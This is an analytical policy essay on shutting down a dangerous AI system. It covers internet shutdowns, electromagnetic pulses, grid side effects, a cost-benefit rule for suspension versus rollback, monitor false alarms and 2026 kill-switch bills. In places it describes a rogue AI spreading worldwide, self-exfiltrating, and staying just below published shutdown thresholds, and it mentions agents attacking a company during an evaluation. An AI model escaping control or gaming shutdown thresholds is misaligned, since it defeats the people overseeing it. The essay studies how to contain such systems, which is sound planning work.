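Vermeer (2025) considers a much worse case in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, in which a catastrophically dangerous AI system has spread around the world. He looked for options that the United States could conceivably use alone and at short notice, and concluded that none is likely to be reliable. One option is to shut down the global internet by interfering with routing, disrupting the domain name system, or physically disconnecting important equipment. He thinks this could slow the AI system's spread and coordination, but it would severely disrupt essential services and would probably be incomplete because the internet has so many alternative paths.

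The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, with no central switch for the routing between them. The networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and if some disconnect, the others try to reroute traffic. Shutting down the internet would need the cooperation of operators in many countries, or some way of forcing them.

Name servers translate names, such as a website's, into numerical addresses. Copies of their records exist all over the world, and computers remember recent answers. A program that already has the address doesn't need a name server. Disrupting name servers could therefore stop people from reaching their bank's website, while an AI system that had saved the addresses of its other copies could still communicate with them.

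Governments have shut down the internet within a single country, which is easier than shutting it down worldwide. During the protests of January 2011, Egypt ordered its internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country's networks went offline within an hour or so. One provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed connected for another three days. Some Egyptians also got online by dialing in to foreign providers over phone lines, so an AI system that needed only one working connection could still have reached the internet.

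Accidental outages are better evidence of what people lose. On 8 July 2022, a faulty update at the Canadian telecoms company Rogers disconnected more than 12 million customers for about a day. Debit payments failed across Canada because the payment network relied on Rogers, and some people couldn't reach emergency services. Rogers' own engineers struggled to respond because they used the same network. In the invented dependency map, hospitals fall back on paper and telephones, but many telephone lines now run over the internet, so an internet shutdown would cut them off along with the model.

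A network failure can also affect the electricity supply. In October 2021 Facebook accidentally disconnected its data centres from one another and from the internet for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, who ran its infrastructure, wrote afterwards that power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and that engineers had to bring services back carefully to avoid a surge. Facebook had often rehearsed losing a data centre but had never rehearsed losing the network that linked them. If officials disconnected many data centres from the network at once, they might cause the kind of drop in demand that worries NERC, even if they left the power on.

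### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead detonated in space sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires on the ground and can damage the electronics attached to them. Vermeer assumes that a single detonation would expose about 100,000 square kilometres to a sufficiently strong field. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Covering 10% of it, which he calls an extreme notional example, would therefore take

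$$\frac{0.10\times 150{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000}=150\ \text{detonations}.$$

Even inside that area, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. It depends on each device's design, the cables attached to it, whether it is switched on, and the building around it. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large computing sites may be particularly well shielded. Long cables pick up more energy than short ones, which makes the electricity grid vulnerable. A pulse could therefore damage the grid while leaving many of the targeted servers working.

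Vermeer says that setting off an electromagnetic pulse would make sense only if it hurt the AI system more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. It would also have to avoid starting a nuclear war, although it would look exactly like a first strike to other governments. He considers the effects on electronics "likely unknowable" unless someone triggers a pulse, because real conditions vary so much.

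Laboratory tests can make estimates of the damage a little more precise. Engineers have exposed equipment to strong electromagnetic fields and found that buildings and surge protectors can reduce the damage. But these tests don't reduce the risk of the worst side effect, a nuclear counterattack.

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI tools that hunt down the dangerous system. These would be more precise but are still speculative, and they might get out of control themselves. Developers could first try them on a closed network, though such tests have limits. The Morris worm, a self-copying program released in 1988, was meant to spread quietly, but it copied itself far more than intended and disabled thousands of computers.

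### What planners can still find out

Planners can test the parts of a power cut separately. In its May alert, NERC asks grid companies to test data centres at full load and at no load, where possible, with the computers installed and working. It also asks them to raise and lower the voltage by 10%, and to install recorders that capture what a site does during a disturbance. An AI shutdown planner could also time how long it takes to stop one server hall completely, including its batteries and generators, after moving its work elsewhere. That would show whether the shutdown method works, but not how the grid would respond if twenty sites disconnected at once.

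Under the alert, grid planners should also collect much of the information needed for a dependency map for a power cut, including when each site switches to backup power, what generation it has, and whether it is used for training AI, answering users' requests or mining cryptocurrency. PJM started its own register of large consumers on 12 October 2026, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. Neither the information collected under the alert nor PJM's register would show which company's model is running in a particular building, so responders would still need to get that from cloud operators.

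Models of the grid can combine these details, but a model without the rule about three dips in a minute would have missed most of the 2024 loss. Engineers can now add that rule, although Bauer (2025) wrote in slides for NERC that they still needed to understand exactly how every facility responds.

A heatwave may provide the next useful measurement of how the grid responds when data centres disconnect on instruction. Federal emergency orders have allowed the grid operator PJM to make data centres switch to their own generators when electricity is short. In early July 2026, PJM warned them to be ready to switch within 15 minutes but didn't need to order the switch (Spotlight PA, 2026). If PJM ever does, recorders at the sites would capture the grid's response. AI planners should ask for that data, because it would come from a disconnection whose risk the grid operator had already accepted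 for other reasons.

The best evidence on deaths from a regional power cut comes from past blackouts. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that deaths in New York City rose by 28% during the blackout of August 2003, or about 90 extra deaths in a city of 8 million. At the same rate, a region of 5 million people would have about 56. But New York got its power back in about a day. People in a region cut off because of an AI system might have to wait until responders were sure the danger was gone, and by then hospitals could be running out of fuel. Weather also affects the number of deaths, so a planner would want separate estimates for summer and winter.

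The Texas blackout of February 2021 is a closer parallel because much of it was deliberate. During a severe winter storm, the grid operator ordered utilities to cut 20,000 megawatts of demand to prevent the whole grid from collapsing. Utilities were supposed to rotate the cuts, but many homes stayed without power for days. Some utilities also made the shortage worse by cutting off gas facilities that supplied power stations, because nobody had registered those facilities as critical. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, but not all of them resulted from the power cuts, since some people died on icy roads. A complete collapse of the grid would probably have killed more people.

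The US energy regulator, FERC, recently rejected a plan by the grid operator PJM to cut off large new consumers first when power is short, and left the states to decide who loses electricity. Unless a state has set the order of cuts in advance, planners for an AI emergency can't say whether a regional power cut would reach data centres before hospitals.

When a single estimate isn't credible, a planner can still set upper and lower bounds. Egypt's internet shutdown cost at least $90 million over five days, or $18 million a day, according to the OECD. This is a lower bound because it mainly covers lost telecoms and internet revenue and leaves out the losses of businesses that couldn't trade. Egypt's entire economy produced roughly $600 million a day, which is a generous upper bound for lost output, though it doesn't cover deaths or damaged equipment. The upper bound is more than 30 times the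 lower one, but even a range this wide may be enough to rule out a shutdown for a minor danger, or to show that cost alone doesn't rule it out for a grave one.

Physical limits can give tighter bounds if planners count every site that could be affected. If three data centres have a combined maximum demand of 1,200 megawatts, disconnecting them can't directly remove more than that, which is less than the loss of demand the grid absorbed in 2024. But if the disconnection disturbs the voltage, nearby data centres may also switch to backup power, so the upper bound has to include every one close enough to react. The most harmful event on record isn't an upper bound, because nobody has yet cut power and networks together across a large region and kept them off.

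### Making society more resilient to a shutdown

Gruetzemacher proposes that governments reduce the harm of the largest measures in advance by strengthening food supplies, pharmaceutical supply chains and backup for the power system, so that people could get through an emergency shutdown of infrastructure. He argues that officials would be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they knew the harm would be manageable. He also expects these preparations to help deter an AI system considering a takeover, because it would be less sure of succeeding.

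The practical case for preparing is strong because governments can stock medicines without first agreeing to slow AI development or making AI systems safe. The same preparations would help in a storm, a cyberattack or an accidental blackout, so the money wouldn't be wasted if no AI emergency came. The deterrence argument is much weaker. It applies only to a system that plans strategically and knows about the preparations, and there is no evidence yet of how such a system would respond.

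Preparation can increase the expected damage from shutdowns if it makes officials more willing to order them. Suppose a regional shutdown would do $100 billion of damage and there is a 1% chance that officials order one in the next decade. The expected damage is $1 billion. If preparation halves the damage from a shutdown, the expected damage falls to $500 million. But if officials also become three times as likely to order one, it rises to $1.5 billion. That increase could be justified if the additional shutdowns stop real dangers, but not if they are false activations. Officials might also trust preparations that nobody has tested under realistic conditions.

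Some preparations are easy to test and likely to be worthwhile even if a shutdown never happens. The US health department publishes counts, by postcode, of the more than 2.5 million Medicare patients who use electrical medical equipment at home. A city could give the most vulnerable patients spare batteries, then visit a sample of homes to check that the batteries work and last as long as advertised.

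Backup for the whole power system is more complicated, because the kind of generators that keep a hospital going during a power cut may also keep a data centre running. If a government only makes electricity harder to interrupt, it also protects the dangerous AI system. Gruetzemacher also suggests giving people physical controls for shutting down energy infrastructure rapidly. These would help only if they also worked on the data centre's own generators. Somebody would also have to guard them against misuse, because they could black out the data centre's neighbours when there is no emergency.

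## Deciding to act when side effects are uncertain

Preparation can make a shutdown less harmful, but somebody still has to decide whether to order one, usually before anyone knows whether the danger is real. Perez uses the stop button on an escalator to illustrate the mistakes of wrongly holding back and wrongly acting. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and was caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button without cause can injure the people riding.

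### The basic rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real, $H$ the harm it would do if nobody acted, $e$ the share of that harm the measure would prevent, and $C$ the cost of the side effects. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $pH$. Acting has an expected cost of $p(1-e)H+C$, because the measure leaves some of the harm and causes its side effects whether or not the danger was real. Acting is therefore better when

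$$p\,e\,H > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{C}{e\,H}.$$

Weather forecasters have used a simpler version of this rule for about a century. *Predictability and economic value* traces it to Ångström in 1922 and gives the example of ice on a road, where someone can pay for protection or risk a larger loss. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give a case where protection costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should pay for it whenever the forecast probability is above 10%. The weather version assumes that protection works completely, but a measure against an AI system may not, so the rule here includes $e$.

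Suppose the invented AI model from the earlier examples may be helping criminals attack banks, and a successful attack would do $2 billion of harm. A 24-hour suspension would have side effects costing $171.1 million and prevent 95% of the harm. A 24-hour rollback would cost $32.9 million and prevent 70%. The expected total losses, including the side effects, are:

| Chance that the danger is real | Do nothing | Roll back | Suspend |
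|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20m | $38.9m | $172.1m |
| 10% | $200m | $92.9m | $181.1m |
| 50% | $1,000m | $332.9m | $221.1m |

Rollback beats doing nothing when $p$ is above 32.9 / (0.70 × 2,000), or about 2.4%. Suspension costs another $138.2 million and prevents another 25% of the harm, so it beats rollback only when

$$p>\frac{171.1-32.9}{(0.95-0.70)\times 2{,}000}\approx 27.6\%.$$

Suspension is better than doing nothing at anything above 9%, so an official who considered only those two options would mistakenly suspend the model at 15%, even though a rollback would cost $63 million less on average.

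The result also depends on how much harm the rollback prevents. If the earlier version has the same fault, the rollback prevents no harm and wastes $32.9 million. If it prevents 35% of the harm instead of 70%, suspension becomes the better choice above 11.5%. Testing the earlier version for the fault can therefore matter as much as estimating the side effects.

Planners can make the same comparison for deaths. Suppose the attack would kill 40 people and the suspension is expected to kill 10. At $p$ = 50%, the suspension prevents 19 expected deaths and causes 10. At 20%, it prevents only 7.6, fewer than it causes, even though it still saves money compared with doing nothing. The formula can't resolve that conflict, and whoever decides should have to say whether they put lives or money first.

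### What the cost estimate is worth

If the suspension costs three times the estimate, or $513.3 million, it beats rollback only when $p$ is above 96%. An official who thinks there is a 50% chance of real danger would suspend the model on the original estimate and roll it back on the corrected one. Suspending it by mistake would cost $230.4 million more on average than rolling it back.

An error of this size is quite possible. By the earlier formula, a suspension that lasts 72 hours instead of 24 costs $507.1 million. Even if the rollback also has to last 72 hours, at a cost of $100.1 million, the threshold is 81%.

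This gives a rough value for studying the side effects beforehand. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the true cost is three times the estimate, and the official again thinks the danger is 50% likely. Without a study, suspension is still slightly the better choice. A study that revealed the true cost would avoid the $230.4 million mistake a quarter of the time, so it would be worth up to $57.6 million in that emergency. If such an emergency happens once in ten years, that is nearly $6 million a year. But if the official thinks the danger is only 10% likely, rollback is better than suspension at either cost, so the study wouldn't change the decision.

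Often nobody can credibly estimate $p$. Decision theorists have a method for such cases called minimax regret. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best choice in hindsight, and the method selects the option whose worst regret is smallest. If the danger is real, rolling back is $361.8 million worse than suspending. If it isn't, suspending is $171.1 million worse than doing nothing. Suspension therefore has the smaller worst regret. If suspension costs three times as much, its worst regret is $513.3 million and rollback's is $32.9 million, so the method favors rollback. The method ignores how unlikely the danger may be, which is a serious fault when the evidence is thin. But it shows that a decision-maker who knows nothing about $p$ has an even greater need for the side-effect estimate.

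The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a decision how large the losses would have to be to justify it. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues suggest doing this for any rule of thumb in *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*. An official who thinks the danger is 5% likely, but suspends the model when a rollback was available, is acting as if the harm would be at least $11.1 billion. If the official doesn't believe the harm would be that large, the suspension was a mistake by the official's own standards.

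### The cost of waiting

Suppose the attack does $20 million of harm an hour, so it would take 100 hours to do the full $2 billion. With $p$ = 0.5, waiting 6 hours has an expected cost of

$$6\times \$20\text{m}\times 0.5=\$60\text{m}.$$

In terms of the rule, the delay reduces $e$ from 0.95 to 0.89.

Waiting may still be better than suspending the model immediately, which has an expected loss of $221.1 million. If six hours of investigation would establish for certain whether the danger is real, the official would suspend the model only half the time, and the expected loss would fall to $195.6 million, including the cost of the delay. Even a conclusive investigation is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about eight and a half hours. If the six hours leave everyone as unsure as before, the delay still costs $60 million.

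Rolling back during the investigation is better still. Six hours on the earlier version cost about $7.7 million and prevent 70% of the harm in that time, which reduces the expected loss to about $161 million. This is a good reason to have a mild measure ready, but it has to be quick. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, and one that slow would finish long after the investigation.

These figures assume that harm builds up steadily. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a highly capable AI system has escaped its operators but hasn't yet set up copies elsewhere. If that window closes while officials wait, and the suspension can then prevent only 30% of the harm, the delay costs an expected $650 million.

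Each hour spent estimating side effects during the emergency also has an expected cost of $10 million. Doing the same work a year earlier takes only the planners' time.

### False activations

Suppose a monitor raises one false alarm per 1,000 workload-days, where a workload is one running AI job, such as an agent. It will produce ten false alarms a day across 10,000 workloads, even though it will wrongly flag any particular agent only about once in three years.

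The chance that an alarm is real depends on how common real danger is. If one workload in a million becomes dangerous on a given day, there will be one real case every 100 days for this monitor to detect, along with 1,000 false alarms. Even if it never misses a real case, an alarm means only a 0.1% chance of danger, well below the 2.4% needed for a rollback.

The same monitor is good enough to stop a flagged agent automatically but not to roll back the whole model. If each stop costs $1,000, stopping only the flagged agent each time costs the company about $1 million over the 100 days and may prevent most of a $2 billion attack. If every alarm instead triggered a 24-hour rollback of the whole model, the model would never return to the current version. That would cost about $3.4 billion over the same period and prevent $1.4 billion of harm.

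A second check can justify wider measures. If it clears 99 of every 100 false alarms without clearing any real ones, about 10 false alarms remain for each real case, and the chance of danger rises to 9%, which is enough for a rollback. If a further check clears nine of those ten, the chance rises to 50%, which is enough for a suspension. The checks have to be independent, because a harmless but unusual program that sets off one monitor may well set off another that uses the same data.

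OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which makes a pause the default after its most severe alerts, suits narrow stops well. With ten alerts a day, the company might need up to five hours a day to check them. The same default would be much harder to defend if it applied to a whole model that hospitals use.

A sound decision rule can produce a high proportion of false alarms. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith apply the weather rule to the fable. Calling six villagers away from work for an hour costs $60, and a wolf would eat $600 worth of sheep, so the boy should raise the alarm whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his alarms could then be false.

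In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) assume that people become less willing to respond as false alarms become more common. In that case it can be better to set the warning threshold above the ratio of cost to loss. The gain is greatest when users are moderately intolerant of false alarms and the forecaster is fairly often highly confident. This applies to a measure that needs cloud operators and customers to cooperate, but much less to a switch the provider controls alone, because repeated false alarms don't make software less likely to execute a command.

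To compare triggers over time, a planner can adapt a formula from the Australian weather-research centre CAWCR, which counts the cost of protection for every alarm, correct or false, and the full loss for every miss. Suppose there are two real attacks in ten years. A sensitive trigger catches both but also causes 30 needless rollbacks. The side effects cost $1.05 billion, and the attacks still do $1.2 billion of harm because a rollback prevents only 70% of the damage, for a total of $2.25 billion. A stricter trigger causes only 5 needless rollbacks but misses one attack, for a total of $2.8 billion. The sensitive trigger costs less overall, even though 94% of its alarms are false.

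Such records are hard to keep honestly. If a provider suspends a model and no attack follows, the suspension may have prevented an attack, or there may never have been one to prevent. The provider can reduce the doubt by saving the evidence and testing the model afterwards. Some cases will still remain unresolved, and the people who ordered the suspension shouldn't classify them.

Gruetzemacher thinks false positives generally rule out automatic triggers for the largest shutdowns, but that automatic triggers with extreme thresholds may be useful if the loss of control has already damaged people's ability to carry out containment measures. The rule can support this, because waiting for a human decision would then make $e$ very small. But a faulty sensor could also make it look as if nobody was able to respond, so independent checks matter most for this trigger.

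### Whether the study must come first

Everything so far assumes an estimate of $C$. Many measures have none, so planners need to decide whether anyone may use them without one.

The case for forbidding untested measures is that nobody can apply the rule without $C$. They may not even know the sign of $e$, which was probably negative at Chernobyl. Economou and colleagues are similarly strict about weather warnings, writing that an agency that can't quantify the losses "should have no right" to issue them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the usual argument for an off switch depends on people being able to find the danger in time, locate it in parts they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. They think this is most likely when the system has clear boundaries and people have tested the procedure well. That supports testing, but it doesn't justify a ban on untested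 measures.

It also makes sense to insist on the study while a system is still new, because $C$ rises as people come to depend on the system, and so does the evidence needed to stop it. In one of Gruetzemacher's loss-of-control scenarios, society has depended on AI for so long that people can't collectively decide to switch it off. A provider that has to report the side effects of a suspension every year would at least see the threshold for stopping the system rise.

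A strict ban is weak because an emergency can require a decision before the study is finished. Economou and colleagues themselves say that people have to decide even when the data are poor, and that issuing no warning is also a decision. Even if the 2.4% threshold for a rollback is too low by a factor of ten, the correct threshold is only 24%. Someone who is 80% sure of the danger should therefore go ahead without a better estimate, but a strict ban would stop them.

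People who would act first argue that a provider can switch a suspended model back on, but nobody can retrieve a model that has copied itself onto thousands of private computers. A needless suspension causes a known kind of loss for a limited time, while a missed chance to act may never return. The technical facts support acting early. Data centres are relatively easy to shut down, but Barnett and colleagues say it's unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers. They also acknowledge that the ability to halt AI could have complex consequences for society, and they don't claim that officials can skip studying side effects.

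Perez's data also suggest that failing to stop is the more common mistake. Two language models from different companies coded reports of harm from a public database of AI incidents, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents Perez kept, nothing stopped the system. But a database of harms will contain few needless stops and few dangers that somebody ended early. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, Perez attributes this to a lack of legal authority or technical capacity, which a study of side effects would not have supplied.

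A shutdown can also cause irreversible harm, such as deaths in a hospital without working computers or a nuclear war that starts with an electromagnetic pulse. The argument for acting first is therefore strong for briefly suspending a model that few critical services use, and weak for cutting off a region's electricity. Officials can also abuse this argument by calling almost any danger potentially irreversible. Anyone who uses it should have to name the step that couldn't be undone and say when it might happen.

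A compromise is to approve measures in advance by tier and require more evidence for wider ones. A provider could stop a single agent after testing the stop on a copy. Suspending a whole model would require a dependency map and some partial drills, and cutting regional power would require an independent estimate of the deaths it would cause. Officials could then act within minutes, because they would have settled most of the argument beforehand. The tiers would also require the most evidence for the measures where a mistake is most expensive. Misjudging the cost by a factor of three would mean an error of $2,000 for stopping one agent and $342 million for suspending a model.

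In a joint release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, propose a graduated response in which the government's tools match the severity of the incident. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, complains that in the Fable case the government had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and adds that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." In the example, the missing middle option costs $63 million when the danger is 15% likely. But their tiers depend on the severity of the incident rather than on what is known about the side effects, so a measure could match the incident perfectly and still have effects that nobody has examined. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), does direct the government to consider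 possible disruption to critical infrastructure.

Lieu also wants to restrict a model first and shut it down only if milder measures aren't enough. That is sensible when the milder step is reversible and takes little time. It could be disastrous when a model has a chance to exfiltrate itself, because the model would learn from the first restriction that more will follow. Tiered approval doesn't require responders to go through the tiers in order, and plans should specify when they may go straight to a wider measure.

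Gruetzemacher's proportional threshold matches the damage from containment to the damage from the incident. The basic rule gives the same threshold if the danger is certain ($p$ = 1) and the measure works completely ($e$ = 1). With $p$ = 0.5 and $e$ = 0.95, the harm has to be at least 2.1 times the side effects, and with $p$ = 0.1 and the same $e$, it has to be at least 10.5 times. For his largest class, he also requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, which brings $p$ close to 1, although he admits that responders may not reach that confidence quickly. He doesn't require anyone to test a measure before using it.

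Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, is much more sceptical. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he says the bill is more likely to be misused, or to create problems "that we can't anticipate", than to solve a cyber emergency. He is criticising a government mandate and doesn't propose side-effect studies as an alternative. His warning partly counts against such studies too, since they can't list problems that nobody can anticipate. It better supports using narrow measures for short periods, with someone watching for surprises. Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the legal minimum and stopping there. A study requirement could easily have that effect if regulators only checked that a document existed.

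Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could do economic harm if someone triggers it too aggressively or without clear standards. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by a software executive, argues that shutting down all of a company's AI because one agent misbehaves would do more damage than the incident. Under the rule, $C$ is large and $H$ is small in that case, and the remedy is to stop only the one agent. The argument is little help when the dangerous system is the model that everyone uses.

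Approval by tier is the most workable of these positions, provided that a missing study leads to limits on the system and not on the emergency measure. If nobody has worked out what happens when a hospital loses a model, the regulator should limit the hospital's use of it until somebody has. If an emergency comes first, officials should still be free to act on their best rough estimate.

### Objections to making the study a condition

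A provider could use the study to block a suspension, because it has most of the data and could delay the work, ask for more tests, or report an enormous cost. Officials could set a deadline and assume a cost if the provider misses it, but assuming a high cost would reward the delay. With the highest inputs from the earlier range, the suspension costs $295.1 million and beats the original rollback only above 52%, so a provider that wanted to stay online would benefit from submitting nothing. Assuming a low cost would punish the provider's customers, who may be in real danger from a suspension. This is another reason to limit where an unstudied system may be used. An appeal shouldn't delay an order once it has been given, and under Lieu and Moran's bill it wouldn't.

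Published estimates could help an adversary. An attacker could use a dependency map to find the hospital with the weakest fallback. An AI system that wanted to avoid shutdown could stay just below a published threshold, or learn which customers to make more dependent on it. Planners can publish the method, the overall range and the name of the reviewer, and give each customer only its own entry. The bill would exempt what companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the map. And if Gruetzemacher is right that credible containment deters a hostile AI system, officials should want it known that they could survive using the measure. They can announce that most of a region's hospitals have working fallbacks without naming any that don't.

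Rare catastrophes are harder to account for because they can dominate the average. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a real danger would do $2 billion of harm and a 1% chance that it would do $1 trillion. The average harm is then about $12 billion, and the threshold for suspending instead of rolling back falls from 27.6% to 4.6%. If the chance of the worst case is 0.1%, the threshold is 18%. No one can tell a 1% chance of an unprecedented event from a 0.1% chance, so the most important input has the least evidence behind it.

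Uncertainty about side effects matters less for a narrow measure. Stopping one agent can do only a fairly limited amount of harm, so even a small chance of catastrophe justifies it, and officials don't have to agree on the exact probability. For the widest measures, both the danger and the response could be catastrophic, and multiplying two guesses won't show which is worse. Gruetzemacher wants the benefit of even the most extreme containment to outweigh the risk of inaction unambiguously. That standard is stricter than the basic rule, and it is reasonable when both estimates are very rough, but officials who follow it will sometimes hold back when they should have acted. The only way to meet the standard more often without lowering it is to reduce the side effects in advance.

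Finally, the people who bear the side effects rarely make the decision. The order against Fable 5 came from Washington, and Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that it cut off users in Britain without warning. Economou and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in weather forecasting, where a false alarm causes different losses for the forecaster and the householder, so they drew up a separate table of losses for each.

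An official who counts all of the harm from the attack but only 60% of the side effects, because the rest fall on foreigners, will suspend too readily. Suspension will look better than rollback once the danger is 16.6% likely, when the threshold should be 27.6%. A provider might bear 30% of the side effects, through lost revenue, but only 10% of the harm from the attack, through lawsuits. If it counted only what it bears, it would wait until the danger was 83% likely. Ignoring the same share of the side effects and the attack's harm leaves the threshold unchanged, so the bias comes from ignoring different shares and not from self-interest as such.

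Making the provider or the government compensate people for needless stops would correct part of this, but it would also make both slower to act unless they were equally liable for failing to stop a real danger. Letting hospitals, payment companies and other heavily dependent users help officials set the tiers would help more, since nobody will have time to consult them in an emergency. Foreign users are the hardest to include. Their governments could ask for a say in the tiers, or at least for notice, but a government that believes it has 90 minutes to stop a dangerous model is unlikely to contact them first.

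## What laws require and what an auditor should ask to see

Lawmakers use the phrase "kill switch" for three different duties: being able to stop an AI system, considering the side effects of stopping it, and testing for those side effects. Nearly all the bills and orders of 2026 focus on the first. By late November 2026, neither Congress nor California had required AI developers to meet even that duty, and the EU's rule for high-risk systems didn't apply yet.

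| | Ability to stop | Considering side effects | Testing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | The largest AI companies would have to keep it | Officials would consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules | No duty | Bill introduced in July 2026 |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Developers would have to demonstrate it | Officials would use the least restrictive measure that is sufficient | Independent experts would test whether the shutdown works | Not binding |
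| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Developers of the most expensive models would have needed it | Developers would have considered disruption to critical infrastructure while shutting down | Yearly outside audits of compliance | Vetoed |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems must build it in | Implied, because the system must halt "in a safe state" | Possibly, under the Act's general testing duty | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

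### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days after the bill became law to write rules requiring these companies to keep the ability to stop the system from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down.

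The bill is less strict than descriptions of it often suggest. It lists measures that the Secretary "shall consider" requiring, so a Secretary could consider the whole list and require none of it. The measures include throttling, disabling individual capabilities, and moving an operation that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. Yet Ted Lieu's office lists throttling among the abilities companies would have to maintain, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* adds disabling individual capabilities.

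If the Secretary required such transfers, a provider could do part of the work itself by sending a suspended model's requests to an older model. But the provider couldn't move a hospital onto paper records, and the bill puts no duty on the hospital.

The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but only when writing the rules. The part of the bill on emergency orders says that action must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident and doesn't mention infrastructure. Before deciding that an incident justified an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom is likely to know how hospitals or power companies would cope with a shutdown.

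A response can also be proportionate to the incident and still be very costly. Under the bill, the government could step in if an AI system's unintended behaviour caused $100 million of damage. The 24-hour suspension in the worked example costs $171.1 million, so stopping the system could do more damage than the incident that triggered the order. The suspension might still be right if much worse damage would otherwise follow.

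Of the bill's provisions, the notice rule comes closest to making a company study side effects. A company that received an order would have to tell operators and users, as far as practicable, about the order and how much it might affect them. The company can't do that well without a dependency map. But the notice would come after the order, and it probably wouldn't reach people such as the law firm whose search tool runs on someone else's model.

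Nobody would have to test anything in advance. Officials would check afterwards that the company had carried out the order. Their report to Congress would have to cover the reasons for the order and the actions taken, but not the harm to users. Homeland Security would also publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, and these could recommend drills. That deadline is 90 days after the one for the binding rules, so companies might have to build their shutdown controls before seeing the standards.

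Under one clause, a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This would make testing less risky, because a company could repair a fault it found in a drill without fear of a fine. But the clause also seems to protect a company that never ran a drill, discovered in a real emergency that its switch didn't work, and then repaired it within 30 days. Limiting the protection to defects found in tests would fix this.

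The fines may also be too low for the largest companies. The Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it defied an order, but a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a system takes in more than the maximum fine each day, on average. The Attorney General could also go to court, however.

It is unclear whether the emergency power would cover either of the two incidents the sponsors cite. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the bill excludes incidents in "structured testing". A company might struggle to claim that exclusion, though, once its agents had left the test. The government restricted Fable 5 after researchers got around its safeguards. Getting around safeguards doesn't clearly match any of the bill's triggers, which include hiding actions from a monitor and pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

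### Prospects in Congress

The Senate has its own proposal, Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to pass it quickly on 16 September by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, so the Senate did not vote on the bill itself.

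Kennedy described the bill as requiring a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, with the company deciding when to use it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. That is a fair question about the scope of the duty, but a hospital could lose such software even if the software has no switch of its own, because somebody may shut down the model it runs on.

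Neither bill had become law by 23 November, when Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three current proposals for emergency shutdowns in Congress and California, none of them enacted. If the two bills don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, they will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities of the next Congress might support kill switches, though he is unsure. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

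### California

The clearest duty to consider a shutdown's side effects was in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. It would also have required developers carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

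That clause gave the duty to the developer, which usually knows more about a model's customers than officials do. But the duty applied while the developer was shutting the model down, when there is least time to assess side effects. If the clause had required the same assessment before release and once a year afterwards, the developer would have had to study side effects in advance.

SB 53, a narrower law that took effect in 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to have a kill switch. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, didn't require one either, but it gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. Their recommendations were to cover whether the law should require developers to have a kill switch, "with the efficacy of the switch verified on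 an ongoing basis" by an independent organisation.

The order doesn't mention the side effects of a shutdown, so a switch that stops a model in two seconds would pass that check even if it left a thousand hospitals without a fallback.

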